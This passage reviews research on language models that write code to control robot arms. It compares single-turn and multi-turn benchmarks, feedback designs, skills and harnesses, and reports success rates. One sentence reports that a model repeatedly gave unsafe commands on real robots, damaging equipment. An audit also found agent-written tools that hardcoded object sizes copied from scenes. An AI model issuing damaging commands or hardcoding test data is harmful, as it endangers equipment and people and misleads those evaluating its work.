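CaP-X includes 187 simulated tasks. Its benchmark, CaP-Bench, uses seven of them: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, re-stacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms and handing an object from one arm to the other. Fu and colleagues tested 12 models, with 100 trials per task in each of eight tiers. In the single-turn tiers, S1 to S4, the model writes one program and gets no feedback on the result. In the multi-turn tiers, M1 to M4, it can write another program after each one finishes, and the scene does not reset between programs.

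| Tier | Functions | Source of object positions | What the model sees after a program has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact simulator data | Nothing |
| S2 | High-level | Cameras | Nothing |
| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | Cameras | Nothing |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | Cameras | Nothing |
| M1 | High-level | Cameras | Printed output and error messages |
| M2 | High-level | Cameras | The same, plus the camera picture |
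| M3 | High-level | Cameras | The same as M1, plus a description of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | Cameras | The same as M3 |

For comparison, seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote programs with the same functions. These averaged 88.5% success in the single-turn tiers. The programmers ran and corrected their code for a few hours on the simple cube tasks and for two to three weeks on peg insertion and the handover, whereas a model in tier S4 had one try. No model matched the human programs under those conditions.

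Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4, and crashing code explained only part of the decline. The step from S1 to S2 makes perception less reliable without changing the functions. Only the step from S2 to S3 removes the high-level functions, but it also adds usage examples. Those examples helped almost every model, so the drop at that step probably understates how much the human-made functions contribute.

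In the re-stacking task, the right actions depend on how the cubes are arranged at the start. When the models had only a short instruction and no picture, they did not write code to check the arrangement first, even though they had functions for looking at the scene, and they failed. Fu and colleagues therefore ran this task across all models only in the multi-turn tiers.

### What to show the model between programs

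Printed output and error messages alone (M1) raised success for most models. Successful programs used this channel to print measured positions or to check whether one cube was now higher than the other. In one cube-lifting trial, the model's next program measured the average height of the cube's visible surface. If the height was above 15 cm, the program reported success. Otherwise, it opened the gripper, moved the arm out of the camera's view, looked again and repeated the grasp. The program had only this one branch and did not check the second grasp.

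Adding the raw camera picture (M2) made the results worse than in M1. Fu and colleagues suspect that models rarely learn from code and pictures of physical tasks together. In M3, the pictures go instead to a separate vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. It describes the scene at the start, and after each program it reports what has changed since the previous picture and whether the task is complete. M3 did better than M1 and M2.

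The description also compares two moments and adds a second model's verdict on the task, so the result doesn't show that words are better than pictures. Fu and colleagues used only Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable model in the benchmark, as the second model, so weaker coding models were getting help from a stronger one. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes a later system that controls which intermediate results and pictures reach the model. The paper reports a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer tokens for GPT-6 Astra.

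For Gemini 3 Pro, feedback made up for the lack of high-level functions. With low-level functions and descriptions (M4), it did better than with high-level functions and a single program (S2), and could do about as well as in M3. But feedback made trials slower. A cube-stacking trial with this model took 20 seconds on average in S2, 61 in M1 and 114 in M3. Feedback that goes through the model also never arrives during a grasp.

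### CaP-Agent0 and trained policies

Fu and colleagues used these results to build CaP-Agent0, an agent that works with the low-level functions and the descriptions of changes. It adds nine helper functions that a model extracted from earlier successful programs, such as one that picks a downward grasp. At each turn it generates nine candidate programs, which a model combines into one. The combined programs tend to contain fallbacks from the start, whereas a model answering alone often adds one only after the failure it guards against has occurred.

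In 100 trials of each task, a version of CaP-Agent0 using three different models lifted the cube 97 times, stacked cubes 98 times and wiped up the spill 100 times. It succeeded 89 times at re-stacking, 74 at the two-arm lift and 20 at the handover, but never inserted the peg. CaP-Agent0 was comparable to or better than the single-turn human programs on four of the seven tasks. The human programs must have inserted the peg at least sometimes, because their average was above 85.7%, the highest possible with a zero on one of seven tasks. The available functions are therefore probably not the only reason the agent always failed at it. Fu and colleagues report that programs remain brittle for behaviours such as insertion and pouring because these need continuous visual feedback.

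The main alternative to a generated program is a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network trained to turn images and an instruction directly into robot motions. Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0 with three of these on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar tasks to see whether a policy has merely memorized them. One alteration swaps the positions of objects. Another changes the instruction, for example from putting the moka pot on the stove to putting the frying pan there. Two of the networks, OpenVLA and π0, averaged about zero throughout. The third, π0.5, did not:

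| Group of 10 tasks | Alteration | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Positions | 17% | 22% |
| Object | Instruction | 1% | 18% |
| Goal | Positions | 38% | 26% |
| Goal | Instruction | 0% | 17% |
| Spatial | Positions | 20% | 12% |
| Spatial | Instruction | 1% | 14% |

CaP-Agent0, the program-writing agent, is clearly better when the instruction changes. When only the positions change, π0.5 leads in two of the three task groups and averages 25% over all 30 tasks, against 20% for CaP-Agent0. But π0.5's results varied more from task to task. It succeeded in at least 88% of trials on seven tasks and failed every trial on eighteen. It put the cream cheese in the bowl 98% of the time, compared with 4% for CaP-Agent0. CaP-Agent0 failed every trial on only three tasks, but its success rate never exceeded 66%. A trained network can thus be far more reliable than a program-writing agent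 on a task that still resembles its training, yet fail completely on another.

Many of the agent's failures came from the functions its programs called. When asked for the alphabet soup can, SAM 3 often marked the tomato sauce can instead. The grasp planner proposed slanted grasps because the camera did not view the scene from above, and the arm knocked over neighbouring objects because it moved without planning around obstacles. Even a correct program can do little about SAM 3 marking the wrong can unless it has another way to tell the cans apart.

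Fu and colleagues also ran CaP-Agent0 on two household tasks from BEHAVIOR, a simulated benchmark, with 25 trials of each. A wheeled humanoid had to find an object that might be out of view, drive to it and pick it up. The agent picked up a radio in 56% of trials, against 36% for a human-written program and 24% for a single generated program (S3). With a soda can, the agent and the human-written program both succeeded in 72% of trials, against 32% for the single generated program. The radio was easy to lose from view at close range, but CaP-Agent0 could move the robot back for a better look. If it knocked the can over, it could compute a new grasp. The samples are small, but as in M1 to M4, the gains come from letting the agent see what had gone wrong.

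### Training a model to write the programs

In another experiment, CaP-RL, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, to write programs for three simulated tasks. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several programs for the same task and makes the model more likely to write those that score above the group's average. They trained it in tier S1 because in S2 a correct program can fail through a perception error, and training would then discourage correct code. They tested the model with camera-based perception, using 100 trials per task in simulation and 25 on a real Franka arm.

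| Setting and task | Before training | After training | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, cube lift | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Simulation, cube stack | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Simulation, spill wipe | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Real robot, cube lift | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Real robot, cube stack | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The gains carried over to the real arm because the program calls functions with the same names there, and only the code that implements them changes. Before training, the model's stacking program moved an empty gripper above the green cube and opened it. After training, the program grasped the red cube first and calculated the placing height from the measured sizes of both cubes instead of adding a fixed 5 cm.

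Both programs sense only once. Training with exact positions did little to encourage any other kind of program, because a second look at an undisturbed cube would seldom increase the reward. CaP-RL is good evidence that a small model can learn to combine high-level functions in the right order, but it does not show that the model learned to use feedback.

### Feedback built into the functions: ARCHITECT

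Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, made different choices for ARCHITECT, a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes programs for a real Franka arm and a person corrects them in ordinary language. Several of its functions contain their own feedback loops. `set_gripper_width` keeps reading the gripper's sensors until the fingers reach the requested width or meet an object. `move_ee_guarded` moves the gripper along one axis and cancels the motion on contact.

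ARCHITECT also provides both a single function for finding a grasp and separate functions for the steps. `detect_objects` takes a text prompt, runs a segmentation model and then a grasp planner, and returns the best grasp. The separate functions return the mask alone, or a grasp for a mask that the program supplies. The language model can use `detect_objects` for an ordinary object and the separate functions when it has to inspect or change the mask.

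The prompt also asks the model to write code that checks the results of grasps, placements and actions on drawers. After each action, the code sends a vision-language model a new camera picture with a yes-or-no question about it. If the answer is "no", the code adjusts one parameter and retries once. The prompt allows open-loop sequences for trivial steps such as returning to the home position. Another function, `verify_grasp`, reads the gripper's width to catch obvious misses before it queries a vision-language model.

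One participant in the tests told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf. The model turned this into a written skill whose central lines are:

```
move_ee_to_pose(place_pose)
move_ee_guarded(axis="z", distance=-0.25, force_threshold=5.0)
set_gripper_width(0.085)
```

Suppose the depth camera places the shelf 4 cm too high. A program that moved to the computed height and let go would drop the box 4 cm. This program keeps lowering the box until the contact force reaches 5 newtons. The guarded move is closed-loop during the descent, but the program doesn't check its return value, so if the shelf is out of reach, the motion ends after 25 cm and the gripper opens anyway.

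In ten trials of each of eight real tasks, ARCHITECT succeeded in 65 of 80 trials, compared with 29 for π0.5, 22 for π0 and 14 for Code as Policies. Before these trials, an expert watched up to five runs of each task and corrected the program after each run. When a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead, ARCHITECT succeeded in 30 trials. Much of ARCHITECT's advantage therefore came from the human corrections, and Chen and colleagues did not test the functions separately. π0.5 did better on the two easiest tasks, putting a banana on a plate in nine trials to ARCHITECT's eight and a block in a basket in ten to ARCHITECT's seven. ARCHITECT failed mainly at grasping, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the off-the-shelf grasp planner.

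The corrections were reusable. Six participants first taught the robot to stand a cup on a table, then had it stand a pasta box on a shelf. Without the skills from the first task, the robot failed for all six. With those skills and no new corrections, it succeeded for four.

### How much to build in

High-level functions help a model that would otherwise get the geometry wrong, but they can hinder a model that would get it right. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent results that show both effects. On 100 altered LIBERO-PRO tasks, ready-made skills raised a weaker model's success from 11% to 63%, but when the strongest model could use only such skills, its success fell from 92% to 61%. Supplied skills can also save time. HexaShell, a robot agent, needed a median of 407 seconds per episode with task skills and 1,020 without them.

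*OpenRUA* (2026) removes nearly all the ready-made help. Its agents get a terminal, a description of the robot and the robot's standard software interface, and they write their own measuring, motion and feedback code during the task. Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.0% on CaP-Bench with this setup. The agent could revise its code many times while the simulator was paused, so the figure cannot be compared with the single-turn results in CaP-X. It does show that strong models no longer depend on the high-level functions for these tasks. On two sets of longer LIBERO-PRO tasks, Opus 5 scored 72.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model in the same harness, scored 24.0%. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents on 25 tasks without exact object poses or ready-made grasp targets, so they have to work out their own.

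A better model is less help when the available functions cannot express what the task needs. For example, if no function sets how stiffly the arm resists contact, the program cannot make the arm yield as a peg meets the edge of a hole. Li and colleagues' GenCHiP system added this control, along with estimates of object poses, and more than tripled performance on delicate contact tasks in one benchmark.

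Some feedback has to stay inside the functions, whatever the model can write, because a call to the model takes seconds and a collision can happen faster. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (Talwar, Nijs and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running on a single workstation, that had nine basic operations for a real arm and wrote most of its own vision code. But the platform ran two tasks internally as blocking operations: lowering the tool until it touched something and detecting that the gripper had stalled. The agent completed 30 of 45 trials with children's toys without human intervention.

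The drawback, as with the cart's motor controller, is that the program text does not show this feedback. "Close the gripper" is a timed command in CaP-X and a sensor-driven loop in ARCHITECT, though the line of code looks much the same in both. A function can partly make up for this by returning what it found. Talwar and colleagues had their object detector return sample counts and warnings along with each position, and the agent could read the gripper's width after a lift. If the fingers had closed further than the object's width, the grasp had failed and the agent could try again.

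## Having the model write the next program after each result

A program can use the result a function returns only if the model included a test for that result when writing the program. Otherwise the harness has to stop, show the result to the model and prompt it for another program. CaP-X's multi-turn tiers worked this way, and so do many agents that operate software, where the method is easiest to follow.

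### Code actions in software agents

Until about 2024, a language model that used software tools usually requested them in a fixed format, such as JSON, a text notation for structured data. Each request named one function and its inputs. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced these requests with *code actions*, in a framework they called CodeAct. The model writes a short Python program, an interpreter runs it, and the harness returns the printed output or the error message. The model then writes the next program or gives its answer. They argued that earlier systems such as Code as Policies struggled to adjust to new observations.

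Suppose an agent has to find which of four shops sells a spare part most cheaply, including shipping. If each reply can request only one call, the model needs eight replies to collect four offers and four shipping costs, and a ninth to add them up and answer. With a code action, it can write this:

```
totals = {}
for shop in ["A", "B", "C", "D"]:
    offer = get_offer(shop)              # price, condition, stock
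    totals[shop] = offer["price"] + get_shipping(shop)
print(totals)
```

The harness returns the four totals, and the model's second reply names the cheapest shop. If shop C's server returns an error, the loop stops and the model receives the error message. The interpreter still holds the totals for A and B, so the next program can skip C and continue with D.

Wang and colleagues first tested 17 models on single function calls, where loops and variables are no help. Code did about as well as the other formats or better for most models, but not for the strongest. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 made 76.7% of the calls correctly in code and 82.7% in JSON. On 82 new tasks that needed several calls, such as planning a trip, the same model solved 74.4% with code actions, 53.7% with requests in plain text and 52.4% with JSON. Code's lead over plain text was 17 tasks. With code, the model also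 needed 5.5 turns on average instead of 7.7, which is the basis for the paper's figure of up to 30% fewer actions. The advantage therefore came from combining calls, since the model was worse at writing a single call in code.

Of the 17 models, 12 did best with code on the longer tasks. The weaker open models solved few of these tasks in any format, and the best open model did slightly better with JSON. All of these models are now out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

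Between two model calls, a program can make only the choices its author wrote tests for. In the shop example, suppose shop B is cheapest because its part is refurbished. A model that reads each offer separately might notice this and rule B out. The loop keeps only the price from each offer, so the model receives just four numbers. If the program ended with a line that ordered the cheapest part, the agent would buy the refurbished one before the model received any results. How much to put into one code action therefore depends on which results might change the plan and which steps the agent can undo.

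Commercial coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code follow the same cycle, and researchers now connect unmodified agents to robots. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight such agents control of simulated robots. Each agent had a workspace where it could install packages, write and run programs, or send the robot one command at a time.

### HexaShell and its Python cells

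HexaShell applies the CodeAct cycle to robot arms. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *HexaShell*, wanted to find out how far a model could get with a small set of general functions and no code written for particular tasks. There are 14 functions in the shared set:

| Purpose | Functions |
|---|---|
| Moving | `goto`, `gripper`, `home`, `wait` |
| Seeing and measuring | `look`, `find`, `measure`, `to_world`, `to_pixel` |
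| Reading the state | `task`, `state`, `things`, `image`, `camera` |

At each turn the model normally writes one *cell*, a piece of Python code run in a session that keeps its variables between cells. The harness returns what the cell printed, any error and any pictures the cell requested. The model reads this output and either writes the next cell or ends the episode and gives a reason. In simulation, only the benchmark's checker can mark an episode as successful.

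With these functions, the model doesn't have to judge distances by eye. When a cell calls `measure("red cup")`, the SAM 3 vision model outlines the cup in pictures from several cameras, and the function uses geometry to calculate where the outlines meet in space. The printed result gives the cup's centre, its size, an angle for the gripper and an estimated error. Measurements of blocks are usually accurate to within a few millimetres, but those of bowls and bottles can be off by 1 to 3 cm. If only one camera sees the object, the result includes a warning and suggests a position for the wrist camera that would add a second view. The model can also call `goto` as a *dry run* to check whether the arm can reach a pose before moving it.

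If an object slips out of the gripper during a movement, `goto` raises an error called `Dropped`, and the rest of the cell does not run. The same happens when an arm stalls against something. The model then gets the error and can look for the object again, whereas the *Code as Policies* program for the coke can would carry on with an empty gripper. The program contains no test for a slip, because `goto` and the harness supply one for every cell. Contact motions, such as pressing or inserting, do not stop early, because the arm is supposed to meet resistance. The model marks these motions in its code.

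One recorded episode shows the division of work. The robot had to press a red button as many times as a number card showed, press a blue button once, and do the same for a second red button and card. The model's second cell included a loop like this one, with some arguments left out:

```
for i in range(2):
    robot.goto("left", (x, y, 0.80), contact=True)   # push down
    up = robot.goto("left", (x, y, 0.85))            # lift clear
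    print("presses:", i + 1)
    if not up.ok:
        break
robot.look("head")                                   # picture for the model
```

This loop checks whether the arm lifted properly, but not whether the button registered the press. It counts its own movements, like the cart program that counted centimetres driven, so it is open-loop with respect to the button. This turned out to be the better choice because an extra press ends the episode in failure. Without written guidance and at a lower reasoning setting, the model failed 7 of 30 episodes, all while pressing. In several of these, it had made a test press or repeated a press it was unsure about. With guidance to count each press once and never repeat one, it succeeded in all 30 episodes. At the highest reasoning setting, it succeeded in 29 without the guidance.

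The recorded episode used five cells and took 86 seconds, covering about four seconds of simulated robot time. Across most RoboDojo tasks, the guided model averaged 27 turns and 134 function calls per episode, or about five calls per turn. About two of those five moved an arm to a new pose. HexaShell's programs are therefore short, and the model decides most of what happens in an episode.

### What a page of guidance adds

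Gao and colleagues ran HexaShell with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on four simulated benchmarks. In one condition the model had only the general functions and instructions. In the other, most tasks also came with a *skill*, about a page of written guidance. Another agent drafted the skills from records of earlier runs, and a person reviewed them. Only 3 of the 205 skills contain code.

| Benchmark | Without skills | With skills |
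|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 42 tabletop tasks for two arms | 69.9% | 85.0% |
| RoboCasa365, 50 kitchen tasks | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO, 156 altered tasks | 78.3% | 96.7% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 50 tasks for two arms | 82.2% | 96.8% |

The developers ran these tests themselves on public episodes, using fewer episodes than the official protocols require. For LIBERO-PRO and RoboTwin, the two columns also come from different episodes. The best evidence for the guidance is a comparison on the same 1,020 RoboDojo episodes, in which 234 succeeded only with skills and 37 only without. Some of these differences are due to chance, since 15 to 19% of episodes also changed outcome after harness changes that had no overall effect, but those outcomes changed about equally often in each direction.

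Most of the useful guidance concerned facts that the model could not see in the pictures. In a task that involved plugging a charger into a power strip, the model without a skill found the charger, gripped it and carried it to the strip, but succeeded in only 9 of 30 episodes. The skill included the facts that the charger falls over if the gripper opens a few millimetres too early and that it never goes in when tilted by 3 degrees or more. With the skill, the model succeeded in 28 of 30 episodes. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, the model failed all 30 episodes because it moved the opponent's discarded tile. With a skill that included the instruction to take a tile from the wall instead, it succeeded in all 30. Feedback from the failed attempts had not been enough, because nothing in the scene showed which tile was wrong.

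The company had earlier tried to put this kind of knowledge into code. One agent acted, and after each failure another agent wrote or repaired tools for the task and tried the same layout again. After 769 rounds, the agents had produced 327 commands in about 78,000 lines of Python. The researchers then froze the tools and reran them on the 420 episodes used to develop them, but only 152 (36%) succeeded. An audit found that the tools for seven tasks contained object sizes copied from the scenes when they should have been measured.

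On another 420 public episodes, the frozen tools succeeded in 157, HexaShell without skills in 284 and HexaShell with skills in 351. This shows that a large body of task code can perform poorly even on the cases used to develop it. It doesn't prove that written guidance is better than code in general, because the two systems also differ in their perception, motion and prompts.

In all the simulated tests, the simulation pauses during each model call, so a conveyor belt stops and a falling object hangs in the air. Only movements use up the episode's time budget. This makes frequent model calls look better than they would on a robot whose surroundings keep changing during the call.

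Gao and colleagues also tested HexaShell on real two-armed robots, where it succeeded in 76 of 90 episodes over nine tasks, including stacking blocks, sorting pens from plush toys and hiding blocks under cups. The real robots had no segmentation service, so the model chose pixels itself and a depth camera converted them into positions. A different OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, wrote the code, and GPT-6 Astra judged the outcomes, which nobody reviewed in full. The total includes only some of the finished episodes for the block tasks. Stacking succeeded in 9 of the 10 reported episodes, but in 18 of all 23 that finished. For unstacking, the figures were 8 of 10 and 14 of 21. Objects in these tasks mostly stay where they are until the robot or a person moves them, so the time a slow model spends thinking has little effect on the results.

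### The same model choosing every movement

GPT-6 Astra scored 69.9% on RoboDojo with HexaShell's general functions, but only 22.5% in a simpler harness that the benchmark's team built. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could control a robot without writing a program. On each turn, the model received three camera pictures and the positions of both arms, and it named a target for one or both arms. Ordinary software planned a path, the arms followed it, and the next message reported how far they were from the target. The model could make up to 100 calls per episode.

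In this arrangement, the model receives the result of each program but cannot correct a movement in progress. Zhang and colleagues tested the feedback by shifting every movement by a random distance of about 10 cm. The model still solved three of eight object-lifting episodes that it had solved before. In one, its output noted that the hand had missed by 129 mm, and it corrected its aim until the grasp worked. When they reversed the coordinate axes, it solved four of the eight, though the altered limits in its instructions may have hinted at the change.

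GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.5%, higher than any of the 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard in September 2026, the best of which reached 19.3%. Two other language models in the same harness scored below 2%. GPT-6 Astra did better on tasks that depended on understanding an instruction than on those that required exact movements, scoring 31% on the open-ended tasks and 4% on the precision tasks. The researchers stopped trials on real robots after the model repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Of the 33 trials they kept, one fully succeeded.

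Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between 22.5% and 69.9% to the harness. It is probably the main cause, since HexaShell measures positions that the model otherwise had to guess from pictures. But the two tests also used different episodes and reasoning settings. The benchmark team used "medium", while the HexaShell test used the highest setting for most tasks. Within HexaShell, successes rose from 615 to 667 of 1,020 between the second-highest setting and the highest, so the setting may explain a modest part of the gap. The comparison also can't separate the effects of writing programs and better measurements, because HexaShell added both.

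Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra play a simulated piano with two robot hands, which need 45 joint commands every twentieth of a second, too many for the model to choose each movement as it plays. Instead, it wrote a controller, practised with it in simulation and revised it. On a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the controller scored 0.902 out of 1 for playing the right notes at the right times. A fixed sequence of joint positions, also produced by the model, scored 0.920. The piano does not move and the notes are known beforehand, so there is very little for feedback to correct in this task.

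### A control function that runs for fifty steps

*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the program run longer between model calls. GPT-5.5 writes a Python function called `control`. At every simulation step, the harness passes this function the latest joint angles and object positions, and the function returns the next joint commands. After $K = 50$ steps, the harness pauses and shows the model new pictures, the previous function and what that function did. The model then writes a new function for the next 50 steps. An episode lasts 500 steps, so it takes about ten model calls.

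The function can store information between steps, so it is a policy with memory. The model replaces the whole policy every 50 steps. Between replacements, the function can follow a box that slides while the hand is approaching. But if the function closes the gripper 2 cm too high, more readings will not fix the mistake, because it is in the code. Naouali and colleagues built the outer loop to correct such mistakes.

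The system attempted 57 simulated tasks, one episode each, and solved 20 (35.1%). It solved 2 (3.5%) when the model wrote a single function at the start and the harness used it for all 500 steps. The paper calls this version "open-loop", but the function still received fresh readings at every step, so it was closed-loop by this report's definitions. The experiment therefore compares a fixed controller with one that the model can rewrite.

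A difference of 20 to 2 is too large to be luck, but the paper is wrong that the confidence intervals are separate in all three groups of tasks. They overlap in the two smaller groups, which have 10 and 17 tasks. The prompt is a more serious problem, because it tells the model to handle only the next phase of the task, and each of its worked examples covers a single phase. The paper describes the version with one call as otherwise identical and mentions no separate prompt for it. If that version had the same instructions, many of its functions may have reached for the object and never carried it, and the gap would overstate the value of rewriting the program after each result.

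The model did repair some mistakes. In 55 of 75 pick-and-place episodes at least one grasp failed, and in 15 of those (27%) a later function lifted the object, typically after three more model calls. In one case the model wrote that the gripper had closed before the hand was low enough, and its next function went lower. Naouali and colleagues give the single-function version a recovery rate of zero "by construction", because they say it never observes the scene again. But the function received the object's position throughout. If it had been written to open the gripper and try again whenever the object stayed on the table, it could have recovered from a simple miss without another model call. The researchers did not measure how often such recoveries happened.

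The system also got exact object positions from the simulator, so it did not have to locate them in images. A typical model call took 18.8 seconds, and the simulation paused during each call.

### Whole motions as tools

In a third way of dividing the work, the model chooses a complete motion and code executes it. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the same company as HexaShell, presents a system of this kind called URAI. Before the tests, a programming agent writes and checks a set of robot tools. During a task, a second model looks at the scene and selects one. A single call to the pick-and-place tool covers the approach, grasp, transfer, placement and retreat. The tool runs until it finishes or is interrupted, and then the model looks again and decides what to do next.

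Ge and colleagues compared this with direct control, in which the model specifies each position of the fingertips. Four models tried five RoboDojo tasks, with five episodes of each. They succeeded in 53% of episodes with the tools and 18% without. Much of the difference came from a block-swapping task, for which the tools included a ready-made procedure for placing a block on a pad. Without that task, the success rates were 42.5% and 22.5%. The tools also reduced the number of motion commands per episode, for example from 21 to about 6 for GPT-6 Astra. Three models finished 1.3 to 1.5 times faster with the tools. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also needed fewer commands but saved almost no time, because it spent longer thinking and looking between them.

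A second comparison used the same tools and changed only whether the model or a program it had already written decided what to do between calls. For the program condition, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could first inspect the scene and do dry runs. Each then wrote one program that called the tools and branched on what they returned, and the program ran to the end without the model. These programs succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes. When the same models decided after every tool call, they succeeded in 28 of 50. In 17 episodes, only deciding after every call succeeded, and in 1 episode, only the program did.

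This comparison is the best evidence in this group of studies for keeping the model in the loop, because both methods used the same models, tools and starting scenes. The program could read the tools' results, so it could have included a response to every failure, but the model would have had to predict those failures when writing it. The model also couldn't test the program on the task and correct it, as a human programmer would, so the result is weak evidence about programs that have been revised many times.

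Writing the program in advance, rather than deciding after each call, shortened GPT-6 Astra's episodes from 9.4 minutes to 7.0, with almost the same number of output tokens. It lengthened Claude Opus 5.5's episodes from 13.4 minutes to 15.1 and nearly doubled the tokens used. These figures exclude the time and tokens spent building the tools.

Better decisions with the same tools would improve results further. A person using those tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes (92%), while the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 60%. When folding clothes, the models often chose a grasp point at the tip of the sleeve, where the robot's fingers closed without catching any fabric.

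The tools also worked on a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten trials of serving hot dogs and all ten of pouring blocks. It folded clothes in eight of ten trials and threw every block into a bowl in seven of ten. It played three games of tic-tac-toe against a person without losing. A game took 5.0 minutes, compared with 13.6 in an earlier study where the same model chose smaller steps, though that study used a different robot.

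### When another model call is worth making

The four arrangements differ in how much happens before the model gets another chance to intervene:

| Arrangement | What runs between model calls | What can correct it during that time | Typical number per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control (RoboDojo team) | One movement to a target | The arm's own motor control | Up to 100 calls |
| HexaShell | One short program | Tests in the program, and errors that stop it | 27 turns with skills |
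| VLCP | One function for 50 steps | The function, using new readings at each step | About 10 calls |
| URAI | One complete motion | Whatever feedback the tool contains | 4 to 10 motion calls |

Success rates from these studies are not comparable across rows because the tasks, models and sensors differ, but the results give some idea of when more model calls help. A call is valuable after an event that the program's author did not foresee or that a simple test can't recognize. For example, a language model can look at a picture of a shirt with one sleeve folded under and change its plan, whereas a program needs a test written for that mistake. URAI's comparison suggests that, even with good tools, current models don't foresee enough of these events when they write a program in one go.

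Extra calls can also do harm, as the repeated button presses did. In another HexaShell episode, the robot had to build a tower from eight pieces. It stacked all eight, but the checker rejected the tower because both lower pillars had come from the same side of the table, which broke a rule the model did not know about. The model then took the top of the tower apart to try a different design, and finished with the lowest partial score. A fixed program would also have failed, but it would have left the tower standing.

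The other argument for fewer calls is that the environment may keep changing while the model thinks. *Embodied First Exam* offers some evidence on this, because its agents could choose how to work. A coding agent labelled the approach in 1,489 sampled attempts. When the simulation paused between commands and the agents had only the robot's sensors, in 61% of attempts they sent one short group of actions at a time and looked before choosing the next. When the simulation kept running while the agents thought, they used a program in 97% of attempts, and in 82% the program ran the control loop itself, so code in effect handled the feedback instead of the model.

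That did not fully make up for the lost time. On the same 54 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 with pauses and 17 without, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 10 with pauses and 4 without. In a soccer match between humanoid robots, agents that wrote walking programs by hand won none of 20 attempts, counting those with and without pauses. All four wins came from agents that used a graphics processor to train a neural network to play.

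A harness can also call the model when a particular event occurs instead of at fixed intervals. VLCP calls the model every 50 steps, even if the grasp is going well or failed 40 steps earlier. HexaShell returns to the model as soon as a function detects a lost object or a blocked arm. This saves calls when nothing goes wrong, but it depends on what the functions can detect and what the model can then do about it. Gao and colleagues found that even with skills, only 46% of the RoboDojo episodes with a slip succeeded, compared with 91% of those without one. Often the model had detected that the object had fallen but had no better way to grip it. Of the 156 episodes that failed with skills, 37 involved neither a slip nor a blocked movement. In most of those, the robot narrowly missed an exact final placement, such as by leaving a coin beside its slot, and no error had stopped the program.

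## Revising a program between runs

A coding agent can run its program, see how it fails, change it and run it again, as Kuroki and colleagues' agents did. The models that wrote whole programs in URAI's comparison could not revise them this way. Because a coding agent reasons between runs, a slow reply does not affect what happens in the scene.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) used a simple form of this procedure. Claude Code received a task description, a simulated robot arm and one camera that measures colour and distance. It wrote a controller, which the simulator called at every step with new measurements. After each episode, Claude Code received the score, a log of the controller's phases, the smallest distance between gripper and object, and pictures from key moments. Before changing anything, it had to state the main problem, whether the cause was in the vision code, the control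 logic or a parameter, and which single change would help most.

The first controller for lifting a cube failed. The log showed that all 500 steps had gone into the "reach" phase, so the arm had never started to descend. The agent concluded that the vision code misjudged depth by 2.5 cm and added a correction. In the second run the gripper closed around the cube, but the pictures showed the cube still on the table. The agent attributed this to the arm pressing down while the fingers closed, and made the arm hold still during the grasp. The third run succeeded, and so did four more from random starting positions.

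Stacking one cube on another was harder. Success stayed at 0% for the first seven versions because the agent kept tuning the motion while the fault was in the vision code. Two errors in converting pixels to positions made the estimated cube positions wrong by 5 to 8 cm. Fixing the first error, a wrong sign, raised success to 33%, fixing the second raised it to 45%, and the next version, with calibrated vision, reached 70%. Other changes, including retries after failed grasps, brought it to 91% by version 20. In the remaining failures, the fingers touched the lower cube while setting down the upper one. The agent identified this cause correctly but found no other way to place the cube, and the search ended there.

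Choosing between versions is difficult because a few trials give only a rough estimate of a program's success rate. Versions 11 to 16 of the stacking program succeeded about 75% of the time, and version 17 succeeded in six of ten trials. A program with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in six or fewer of ten trials about 22% of the time, so this result doesn't show whether version 17 was worse. Results also depend on which agent is used. OpenAI's Codex with GPT 5.3 solved none of Kumar's three tasks within the same number of revisions.

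### Feedback across runs and within a run

Revision is a slow form of feedback that affects only later runs. The cart on the tilted track travels at 8 cm per second, so the fixed sequence "drive for ten seconds, stop" leaves it at 80 cm. An agent that reads this result can change ten seconds to 12.5, and the next run ends at 100 cm. Trial and error has improved the sequence, but it is still open-loop, so if someone levels the track, the cart runs on to 125 cm.

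The agent could instead have added a position sensor and driven until the reading matched the target. This version also ends at 100 cm on the tilted track, and it still does when the track is level. Both versions pass the next run if the track is unchanged, so the agent can't use that result to decide which one to keep.

Written as a formula, with $P_k$ for the program used in run $k$ and $R$ for the coding agent, the slow loop is

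$$P_{k+1} = R(P_k, \text{record of run } k)$$

while inside run $k$ the program $P_k$ stays the same and either uses new observations or doesn't.

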